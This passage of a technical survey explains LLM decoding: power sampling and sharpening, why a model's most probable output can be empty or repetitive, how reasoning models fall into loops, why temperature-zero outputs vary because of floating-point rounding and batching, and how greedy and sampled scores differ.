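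Zhou and colleagues kept Karan and Du's method but changed where the rewriting starts. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so the model rewrites details but keeps the same approach. Zhou and colleagues' version favours positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. A language model judge classed 19.6% of these positions on MATH500 as real decision points, compared with 5.6% of random ones. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 73.1% to 79.0% on MATH500 but barely changed on HumanEval. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) addresses the same problem by running two samplers in parallel, a low-α one that explores freely and a high-α one, and letting them swap texts.

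A simpler method draws several ordinary samples and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Zhou and colleagues gave this method about as many tokens as their own sampler. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.6% with a single ordinary sample, 75.7% with the simpler method and 78.8% with their sampler. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating more text and preferring probable responses, and their sampler added about 3 points.

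*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that the samplers' gains do not come from the power distribution. It found that the results changed little with α, and describes the samplers as searches for high-probability text. In Ji and colleagues' method, for example, the powered probabilities of long continuations can differ by factors of more than 10⁴⁰, so an estimate that averages eight of them depends almost entirely on the largest. If the paper is right, the accuracy scores still stand, but they are not evidence of what exact samples from the power distribution would look like.

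Favouring probable responses also helps only if the correct ones are more probable. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact. If P is the chance that a sample from the power distribution is correct, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, both measured under the current power distribution. Raising α helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. If ba were the only correct response in the two-token example, raising α from 1 to 4 would cut accuracy from 29% to 14%. On 20 questions from MATH500, Xiao and colleagues found that the best α varied widely. One question needed α = 16, while the model already answered another correctly every time at α = 2.

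### Which goals make greedy decoding the right rule

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response, but whether this matters depends on what the response is for. Trauger and Tewari assume a model whose probabilities exactly match those of the source of the text it predicts, and ask which decoding rule gives the lowest expected error for a given goal.

If only an exact match counts, the best response is the mode, and greedy decoding finds it only when every token of the mode ranks first at its step. If each correct token earns credit separately, the best response has, at each position, the token that is most probable when averaged over everything that might come before it. In the two-token example, b is more probable at both the first position (0.56) and the second (0.44 + 0.27 = 0.71), so the best response is bb, the least probable of the three that can occur. It matches 1.27 tokens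 on average, compared with 1.15 for ab and 0.85 for the greedy path, ba. Greedy decoding is not the best rule for either goal, even though it chooses tokens one at a time.

To see how often this happens, Trauger and Tewari generated random text sources with vocabularies and responses of at most eight tokens. They tested greedy decoding and versions of it that look several tokens ahead. When each token was scored separately, these rules missed the best response about 10% of the time, even for short responses from sources that strongly favoured a few tokens. The rules did better when only an exact match counted. The sources were kept very small because checking every possible response took about 11 hours. Since they were also artificial, the figures do not apply to real language models.

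Sampling at T = 1 is the right choice when the goal is to produce text as varied as the source's. Greedy decoding fails completely at this because it gives zero probability to ab, which the source produces 44% of the time. Other temperatures also distort the frequencies, except when all possible continuations are equally likely or only one is possible. Trauger and Tewari associate exact matching with looking up a correct answer and varied text with creative writing, and conclude that no single decoding rule suits both.

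Most evaluations of reasoning have neither of these goals, since they accept any response that reaches the right answer. Suppose ba and bb reach the same answer, and ab reaches a different one. The answer shared by ba and bb has a total probability of 0.56, although ab is the most probable single response. Greedy decoding misses ab but gives the most probable answer. With α = 2, the power distribution lowers that answer's probability to 0.45, because it sharpens the probabilities of ba and bb separately instead of adding them first. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) raises this objection to power sampling and proposes adding up the probabilities of all responses with the same answer before sharpening.

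## Why the most likely text can be untypical, empty or repetitive

Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of 0.51¹⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10³⁰. A particular sequence of 51 heads and 49 tails is only a seventh as likely, but there are about 10²⁹ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. About 96% of the time, the coin lands heads between 41 and 61 times, but someone who saw only the most likely sequence might conclude that it never lands tails.

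In information theory, a sequence is typical if its log-probability is close to the average for its source. For 100 flips of this coin, the average is −69.3, and nearly all sequences are within 0.6 of it. The log-probability of 100 heads is −67.3, which makes that sequence too probable to be typical. Greedy decoding would find the mode here, as it failed to do in the two-token example, but the mode is 100 heads, which is unlike almost everything the coin produces.

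Suppose the top-ranked token always has a probability of 0.9, whatever text precedes it. Sampling 100 tokens at T = 1 then reproduces the greedy response about 3 times in 100,000. On average, a sample contains ten tokens that the model did not rank first, while the greedy response contains none.

A rare wording can still give a common answer. "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" are different responses with the same meaning, and a long explanation may have millions of such variants. A response that appears 3 times in 100,000 samples may therefore give the same answer as 95% of samples, or as 5% of them. To find out which, an evaluator has to draw samples and group them by meaning.

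### Empty translations

Much of the early evidence that a model's mode, its single most likely output, can be bad comes from machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the exact modes of an English–German translation model. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) reports that the mode was empty for 51.8% of sentences in that study. For those sentences, ending the output immediately was more probable than any single translation.

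The most likely output can be empty even when a model almost always translates. Suppose a sentence has 50,000 acceptable translations, each with a probability of about 2 in 100,000, and an empty response has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The empty response is the mode because it is five times as probable as any one translation, but sampling produces it only about once in 10,000 attempts. Greedy decoding never produces it if at least one ordinary first word has a probability above 1 in 10,000, so missing the mode is an advantage here. A wide beam search is more likely to find the empty response, and researchers had already noticed that translations often got worse as they widened the beam.

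In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) measured how rare these outputs are. "MAP decoding" means searching for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. The ranges in the table cover all six directions.

| | Sentences held out from the training data | Separate test sentences |
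|---|---|---|
| Beam search output appears in the 1,000 samples | 54.3–92.2% of sentences | 4.8–49.3% of sentences |
| Empty string appears in the 1,000 samples | 7.2–29.1% of sentences | 2.8–33.3% of sentences |
| Average share of total probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 0.2–9.1% |

For many sentences, the beam search output was so rare that it never appeared in the samples. Empty strings were also rare. For sentences where they did appear, they came up an average of 1.2 times per 1,000 samples.

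The rare beam search outputs were still good translations. The average sample never scored higher than beam search on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation, and in one case it scored 14 points lower. Eikema and Aziz also tried choosing, from 30 samples, the one most similar to the rest. This method uses agreement between differently worded samples. If all 1,000 samples differ, counting them cannot separate an empty string from a good translation, but the empty string resembles none of the others. The method scored 26.0 on the test sentences for Nepali and Sinhala, compared with 24.3 for beam search, but 34.4 for German, compared with 37.1.

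### Competing explanations for a bad mode

Eikema and Aziz argue that the mode is poor evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong. Many researchers had read empty modes that way, and blamed the models' design or training. When a model spreads its probability thinly over many good translations, none of them is very probable, and the mode can be almost arbitrary. On held-out sentences, samples from their models were fairly close in length to human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. A model with a general bias towards short translations would have produced short samples too.

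Thin spreading explains why each good translation has a low probability, but not why an empty one has a higher probability. Yoshida and colleagues argue that slight contamination of the training data is enough. Suppose a prompt has N good responses, all equally common, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of K bad responses instead, also equally common. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each good response a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/K. The bad responses are more probable when

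ε > K / (N + K).

Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad responses. For a bad response to be the most likely output of a perfect model, more than a third of the training examples would have to be bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts and the same number of bad responses, a share of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough. Even with one bad example in a trillion, the model's most likely output would therefore be bad, although sampling would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts.

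Yoshida and colleagues' measurements fit this account. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of that Llama model. Most of the prompts for which Llama had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, which have few good responses. In the translation model, longer sentences had empty modes more often. The probability of an empty translation fell with length, but the probability of each good translation evidently fell faster.

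The researchers also searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a complete sentence, the result was nearly always fluent and relevant. If the model's estimates were badly wrong in general, the search should have found other poor translations once the empty string was ruled out.

None of this shows that the estimates are correct, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that real models contain errors. They also did not measure how contaminated the training data was. An earlier experiment they describe provides more direct evidence. Ott and colleagues (2018) added untranslated copies of sentences to the training data, and searches for probable translations then produced more bad outputs. The explanations are compatible, because when probability is spread thinly over many good responses, either contamination or a small error in the estimates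 can make a bad response the most likely one.

### Why moderate sharpening can still help

Lower temperatures and the power distribution improved scores in the experiments described earlier, even though the exact mode is often bad. They help because small mistakes add up over a long text in ordinary sampling. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. The average sample contains ten mistakes, and only about 3 samples in 100,000 contain none, but the mode has none. If each word has only one possible misspelling, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2% per word, and 29% of stories have no mistakes. At a temperature of 0.25, about 98% have none.

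Sharpening can therefore remove many small mistakes well before it makes a rare bad response common. In the example with 50,000 translations, the power distribution gives the empty response a probability of 0.05% at α = 2, 1.2% at α = 4, 24% at α = 6 and 99.5% at α = 10. Low temperature does not carry this risk here, because it makes an improbable end marker even less probable at the first step. However, the model may start repeating itself at low temperature.

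### How repetition sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2019 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which showed that beam search and low temperatures can produce dull, repetitive text. According to Pipis, Garg and colleagues in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), the problem became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that a model looped at low temperatures when it wrote a long chain of thought, but the same model never looped with its chain of thought switched off.

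A loop tends to strengthen itself, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) observed this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose next-token distributions became sharply concentrated as soon as a loop began. Greedy decoding leaves the loop only if some other token becomes more probable than the one that continues it.

Sampling from the full distribution always leaves some chance of escaping a repetition loop, but truncation can remove that chance. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards every alternative. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested this with a range of repeated passages. During the last ten repetitions, escape was impossible for between 71% and 100% of the passages under top-p 0.9, but for none of them without truncation.

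### Which reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature zero.

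| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

A looser definition, ten appearances of a 10-gram, would raise the figure for QwQ-32B to 49%. The researchers read responses that met only the looser definition, and in nearly all of them the repetition was harmless, such as repeated use of the same algebraic expression.

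The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the OpenThinker3 models, which their developers trained on QwQ-32B's responses, a method called distillation. The smaller OpenThinker3 model loops in 30% of responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop at the same rate, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Even a small error can swap the ranks of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

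Harder problems usually caused more loops. The 1.5B student looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more on easier problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated a remark about producing it in plain text. This happened more often on problems they could solve.

In a problem about sorting twelve letters into six random pairs, the student counted the possible pairings correctly but then got stuck in a loop, restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student continue greedily five times, and it looped every time. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and asked GPT-5 whether each contained a key insight into the problem. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's continuations did, but only 1 of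 the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student could therefore find a useful next step through sampling, but greedy decoding did not produce it.

### Two causes of loops in a graph task

To study how errors in learning lead to loops, Pipis and colleagues built a task in which they knew the right probability of every step. In a small map, a start point leads to a junction with five branches, each ending at a different point, and one of these endpoints is the goal. The model reads a list of connections between randomly numbered points and writes a walk from the start to the goal. They trained a model of about 85 million parameters from scratch on example walks. At each point, these walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3, much as a chain of thought sometimes abandons an approach and starts over.

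Returning to the start is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch at the junction is hard. A model that cannot distinguish the branches divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most likely action, so greedy decoding goes back every time it reaches the junction. More generally, if an easy action has probability p in the training data and the model cannot distinguish the right action from n − 1 others, each of those n actions gets (1 − p)/n. The easy action ranks first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable actions are enough.

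Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", although it results from ordinary training to predict text and involves no attitude to risk. The trained model behaved much as calculated. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of tests because many walks went back and forth between the start and the junction. The rate for picking a branch at random is 20%. When shorter branches made the right choice easier to learn, greedy decoding did not loop.

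Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the branch was wrong. The correct probability for each branch was therefore always 0.2. The model learned these probabilities with small errors, but the errors persisted within a walk. On 80% of return visits to the junction, the model ranked the same branch first as it had on the previous visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At the higher temperatures tested, the same model reached the goal about 99% of the time.

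The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of return visits. Greedy decoding never chose that branch, so the model was not simply copying its earlier choices. In one of its AIME attempts, the student similarly reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

This kind of loop may not require an error in learning. Even if all five branches had a probability of exactly 0.2, a fixed tie-breaking rule would choose the same branch every time. The training walks don't teach the model to avoid a branch that has already failed. When Pipis and colleagues changed the walks to slightly favour unvisited branches, greedy decoding reached the goal in every test and never repeated a branch.

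A few repetitive training examples can make loops worse. In a further experiment on the harder task, 1 in 1,000 training walks only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This barely affected the model's probabilities early in a walk, but once the model had begun to loop, the probability of returning to the start again rose towards 1.

### Whether a higher temperature removes the cause

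Raising the temperature reduced looping in all the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested, and DeepSeek says its recommended temperature range is meant to prevent endless repetition. In the graph task, raising the temperature worked well when the learning errors were small. With randomly chosen branches, the model's walks at T = 1 averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for a perfect model.

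Raising the temperature worked less well when the right branch was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues trained a version of the model on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, so that it could recover from a bad choice. At T = 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time and its walks averaged 67.4 tokens. A perfect model would almost always reach the goal, with walks averaging 24.6 tokens. The higher temperature broke up the loops, but the model still gave the right branch too little probability. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students write longer responses than their teacher even at temperatures where they rarely loop, though long responses in real models can have other causes.

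Other studies also found that higher temperatures reduce loops without eliminating them. When Qwen3-8B reviewed 200 stories in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), it looped on 14.5% of them under greedy decoding and 4.5% at T = 1. *Circular Reasoning* found that loops of numbers persisted at T = 1. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a substantial share of failed attempts at AIME problems kept returning to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling.

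### Loops and test scores

A looping response often reaches the length limit without a final answer, and the scoring program marks it wrong, just as it would a response with faulty reasoning. In the graph task, the same model succeeded in 44% of tests under greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling, so a greedy failure caused by a loop is not evidence that the model cannot solve the problem.

A looping response doesn't show whether the model can solve the problem. Loops are more common on hard problems, and in the letter-pairing example the student rarely found a key insight even with sampling. The evaluator has to test the question again in a way that avoids the loop. Reading the looping response also helps, because a Phi-4 model may have given the correct answer before it began to repeat.

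Loops may account for some of the differences between greedy and sampled scores. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, which looped in 37% of greedy responses in the AIME experiment, averaged 71.6% with greedy decoding and 78.5% with sampling. QwQ-32B, which looped in 4%, averaged 82.6% with greedy decoding and 82.4% with sampling. We would expect this pattern if loops lowered the greedy scores, but two models are too few to establish that they did, and Wu and colleagues did not count loops.

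Greedy decoding can also make responses much longer even when the model still reaches an answer. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that build 3D objects. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used about 63,000 tokens of reasoning per task at temperature zero, compared with about 4,000 at a temperature of 0.7. Running all 212 tasks cost $20.34 at temperature zero and $2.47 at 0.7. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show this increase. Gao and colleagues do not say whether Flash Lite was looping, but its programs ran more often at temperature zero than at a temperature of 2, so at least some of the long reasoning ended in a usable program.

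In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave reasoning models 160 questions about the best explanation for a pair of events. Some questions triggered long loops under greedy decoding. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the number of reasoning tokens was 2,801 with greedy decoding and 224 with sampling. Part of this difference arises because the sampled figure for each question was an average over 25 runs, which reduces the spread.

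A loop counts as a failure when a test is meant to measure how a model behaves at temperature zero. If a company runs its product at that setting, its users will get the looping responses, even if the model could have solved their problems at a higher temperature.

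## Does temperature zero give the same answer every time?

A model set to temperature zero often does not give the same answer every time, because its probabilities are calculated with rounded numbers and the rounding can differ between runs. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The makers of several recent commercial models no longer let users set the temperature at all.

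### How rounding changes the top-ranked token

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

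Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

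A model's score for one token depends on a huge number of such sums, and the software chooses the order of addition for speed. Servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. With a large batch, each processor core can compute a complete sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, computes them on different cores and adds the results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this change in the order of addition with batch size as the main reason that the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no user can see or control.

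A common alternative explanation is that cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, so the order in which the hardware adds their results also varies. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes this and quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of the mistake. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, gives exactly the same result every time. According to the lab, the operations a model uses to write text are repeatable as long as the batch stays the same. If so, engineers can remove the variation by making the order of addition independent of the batch. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware directly, so their measurements hold under either explanation.

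Rounding changes the greedy path only where the top two tokens have close scores. Yuan and colleagues show the step at which two greedy answers to the same question split. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is about e^0.125, so the two tokens' scores in the first run differed by about 0.125. That is the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, one rounding step would account for the whole six-point lead.

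After the split, the model computes probabilities from different text in each run, so the two responses can become more different without any further rounding differences. Longer responses have more steps at which a split can occur. If rounding changed the top token at 1 step in 10,000, it would change about 2% of 200-token answers and about 95% of 30,000-token chains of thought.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

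Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

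The 992-to-8 split reflects how often rounding in the server's batches put each token ahead, so it does not mean that the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%.

To remove the variation, the lab rewrote the three types of operation that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. One of these is attention, in which the model combines information from the earlier tokens. Standard software may divide 1,000 earlier tokens into equal parts, such as four of 250, with the number of parts depending on how many cores are free. The lab's version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 responses were identical.

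The new code was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, standard software produced 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds. The lab's first version took 55 seconds, and its final version, with faster attention, took 42, a 38% reduction in throughput. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running open models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that making output repeatable reduces a server's throughput by about 33%.

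The lab notes that a different GPU or software version can still give different results. The fix also leaves the near-tie in place, but because it produces the same token every time, repeated runs don't show the evaluator that another token was almost as probable.

### How much test scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the mathematics contest used in the looping experiments. FP16 is another 16-bit format, slightly more precise than bfloat16 for numbers of ordinary size. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of the score across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of a response's length, averaged over the problems.

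| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their scores varied much more than the other two models' scores. The paper's summary describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. On a 30-problem test, the same model's scores therefore differed by at least six problems, even with the same prompts and decoding rule.

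The changes in length are also large relative to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Loops may explain part of them, though Yuan and colleagues did not count loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B often looped on AIME problems in Pipis and colleagues' greedy runs, and a rounding difference could determine whether a response enters a loop.

Much of the variation doesn't show up in accuracy on larger tests. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy in bfloat16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for the four models. But for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, more than 90% of the problems had responses that differed between set-ups in bfloat16, while only 2.2% did in FP32. Accuracy in bfloat16 presumably varied so little because many of the differing responses reached the same answer and gains on some problems offset losses on others.

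FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. As an alternative, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and responses differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but prefer averaging several sampled runs when enough compute is available. When they averaged 64 samples per AIME problem, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B across six set-ups was 0.37 points.

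Users of commercial services cannot choose the number format or the batch size. To measure how much results vary for such users, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst runs.

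They also report a gap of up to about 70% between two composite scores, not two individual runs. One score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the other only if all ten did. For Mixtral 8x7B on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%.

The wording varied more than the answers. On a task about following directions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but the same text for only 46%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time for half the questions and the same text every time for none. Across the models, longer responses tended to be less stable, as we would expect if each extra token is another chance for the runs to diverge.

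Atil and colleagues could not see how the commercial servers worked, but one check supports the batch explanation. The hosted version of Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten runs for only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When they ran the model on their own GPUs, without the techniques servers use for speed, its output was the same every time. All five models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current services.

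### Dai and Fan's repeated counts

Dai and Fan requested temperature zero from all 205 models in their study of counting, but 33 did not let users control it. The 27 models from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family rejected the setting. Five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, either rejected or ignored it, and one Google model ignored it. A further 25 models did not accept a seed, which would have been another way to make sampling repeatable.

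To see how much this matters, they reran part of the counting test five times on each of ten models. A model usually counts a row of identical letters correctly up to a certain length, its boundary, and fails soon after. The reruns covered the lengths around this boundary. Only one of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a temperature control. They ran it at zero for comparison because it was the most recent model in the study that supported the setting.

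The table shows five of the ten models. "Agreement" is the share of lengths at which all five runs were right or all five were wrong. The next column gives the agreement expected if each reply were independently right with a probability equal to the model's average accuracy for that length.

| Model | Temperature | Agreement | Expected from independent draws | Standard deviation of the boundary |
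|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 83% | 87% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no control | 85% | 88% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no control | 75% | 81% | 6.0% |
| o3 | no control | 71% | 78% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | no control | 39% | 52% | 1.7% |

Temperature zero did not make Sonnet 4.6 repeatable. Its agreement was 83% rather than 100%, no better than independent draws would produce, and its boundary moved more than that of any other model. Eight of the nine models without temperature control had lower agreement, but Sonnet 4.6 also had more lengths at which it was almost always right or almost always wrong, which raises agreement even between independent draws. All ten models fall below the agreement expected from independent draws, though the expected figures may be slightly too high, as they would be if Dai and Fan estimated each length's accuracy from the same five replies.

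The experiment shows that a model can run at temperature zero, as requested, and still vary about as much as models that sample. The estimated boundaries were fairly stable despite this variation, because each estimate combines replies at many lengths. The experiment ran only one model at temperature zero, so it cannot show how commercial models in general behave at that setting. It also cannot separate rounding from other causes of variation on Anthropic's servers.

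### What the companies now allow

Anthropic removed the temperature setting in stages. In October 2025, it told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Its *Release notes* for November 2026 still refer to requests that change the temperature of Sonnet 4.6. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers its newest models, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. The guide lists this restriction as carried over from Claude Opus 5. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, specifies that any temperature other than the default causes an error in Fable 5.1, the previous version.

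*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times because OpenAI does not let users set the model's temperature. Google still documents temperature as an adjustable setting, although Gemini 3.7 Flash ignored it in Dai and Fan's study. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed. Anthropic's documentation, which Didenko and colleagues quote, warns that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

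For many leading models, only the developer can run greedy decoding. Outside evaluators get samples drawn with settings the developer chose, and cannot compare them with the greedy output. Anyone with the weights of an open model can still run it greedily and fix the hardware, number format and batch size.

### What a "temperature 0" label may describe

A paper that reports "temperature 0" may be describing a request that had no effect. The evaluator sees an error if a service rejects the setting, but a normal-looking response if the service ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, it also does so for Sonnet 5, which rejected the setting in Dai and Fan's test, so the same model can return an error or sample without warning depending on how the request reaches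 it.

The evaluator's own software can also drop the temperature setting. Agno, a library for building AI agents, used to treat a temperature of 0 for Claude as if the user had left the field blank. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the request then ran at the default temperature, which is close to 1. Anyone who used Agno to test Claude at temperature 0 before the correction in May 2026 would have been sampling at the default temperature instead.

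Repeating a prompt does not always show why the answers differ. Dai and Fan sent one prompt eight times at temperature zero to a company reselling access to Claude, got two different answers, and concluded that the service was sampling, but rounding alone could have produced both. When responses are long, where they diverge is a better clue. The Feynman responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, whereas sampling at a temperature near 1 would usually have separated many of them much earlier.

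## How greedy scores compare with average scores from sampling

A model's greedy score can be far from the average score of its sampled responses, even when every greedy run gives the same text. The greedy score measures how many questions the model gets right when it always takes its top-ranked token, while the sampled average measures how often its sampled responses are correct.

### One-token answers

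Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with a single token, and its probability of answering correctly at T = 1 is p. If each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the average score over many samples is close to p. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable token, so it scores 0 when p is below 1/2 and 1 when p is above 1/2, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99.

The effect on a whole test depends on how p varies from question to question. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling and greedy decoding both score 1/2 on average. But greedy decoding scores each question either 0 or 1, which raises the variance across questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

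The mean changes too if easy questions are more common. Let the density of p be 2p, so that questions with p near 0.8 are twice as common as questions with p near 0.4. The two means are

sampling: ∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

greedy decoding: the share of questions with p above 1/2 = 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4.

Greedy decoding therefore adds 8.3 percentage points without changing the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the even spread from 0 to 1 and a similar case in which p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The table compares these with the density 2p and its mirror image, 2(1 − p), which represents a test with more hard questions.

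| How p varies across questions | Mean, sampling | Mean, greedy | Variance of p | Variance of greedy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Density 2p | 66.7% | 75% | 1/18 | 3/16 |
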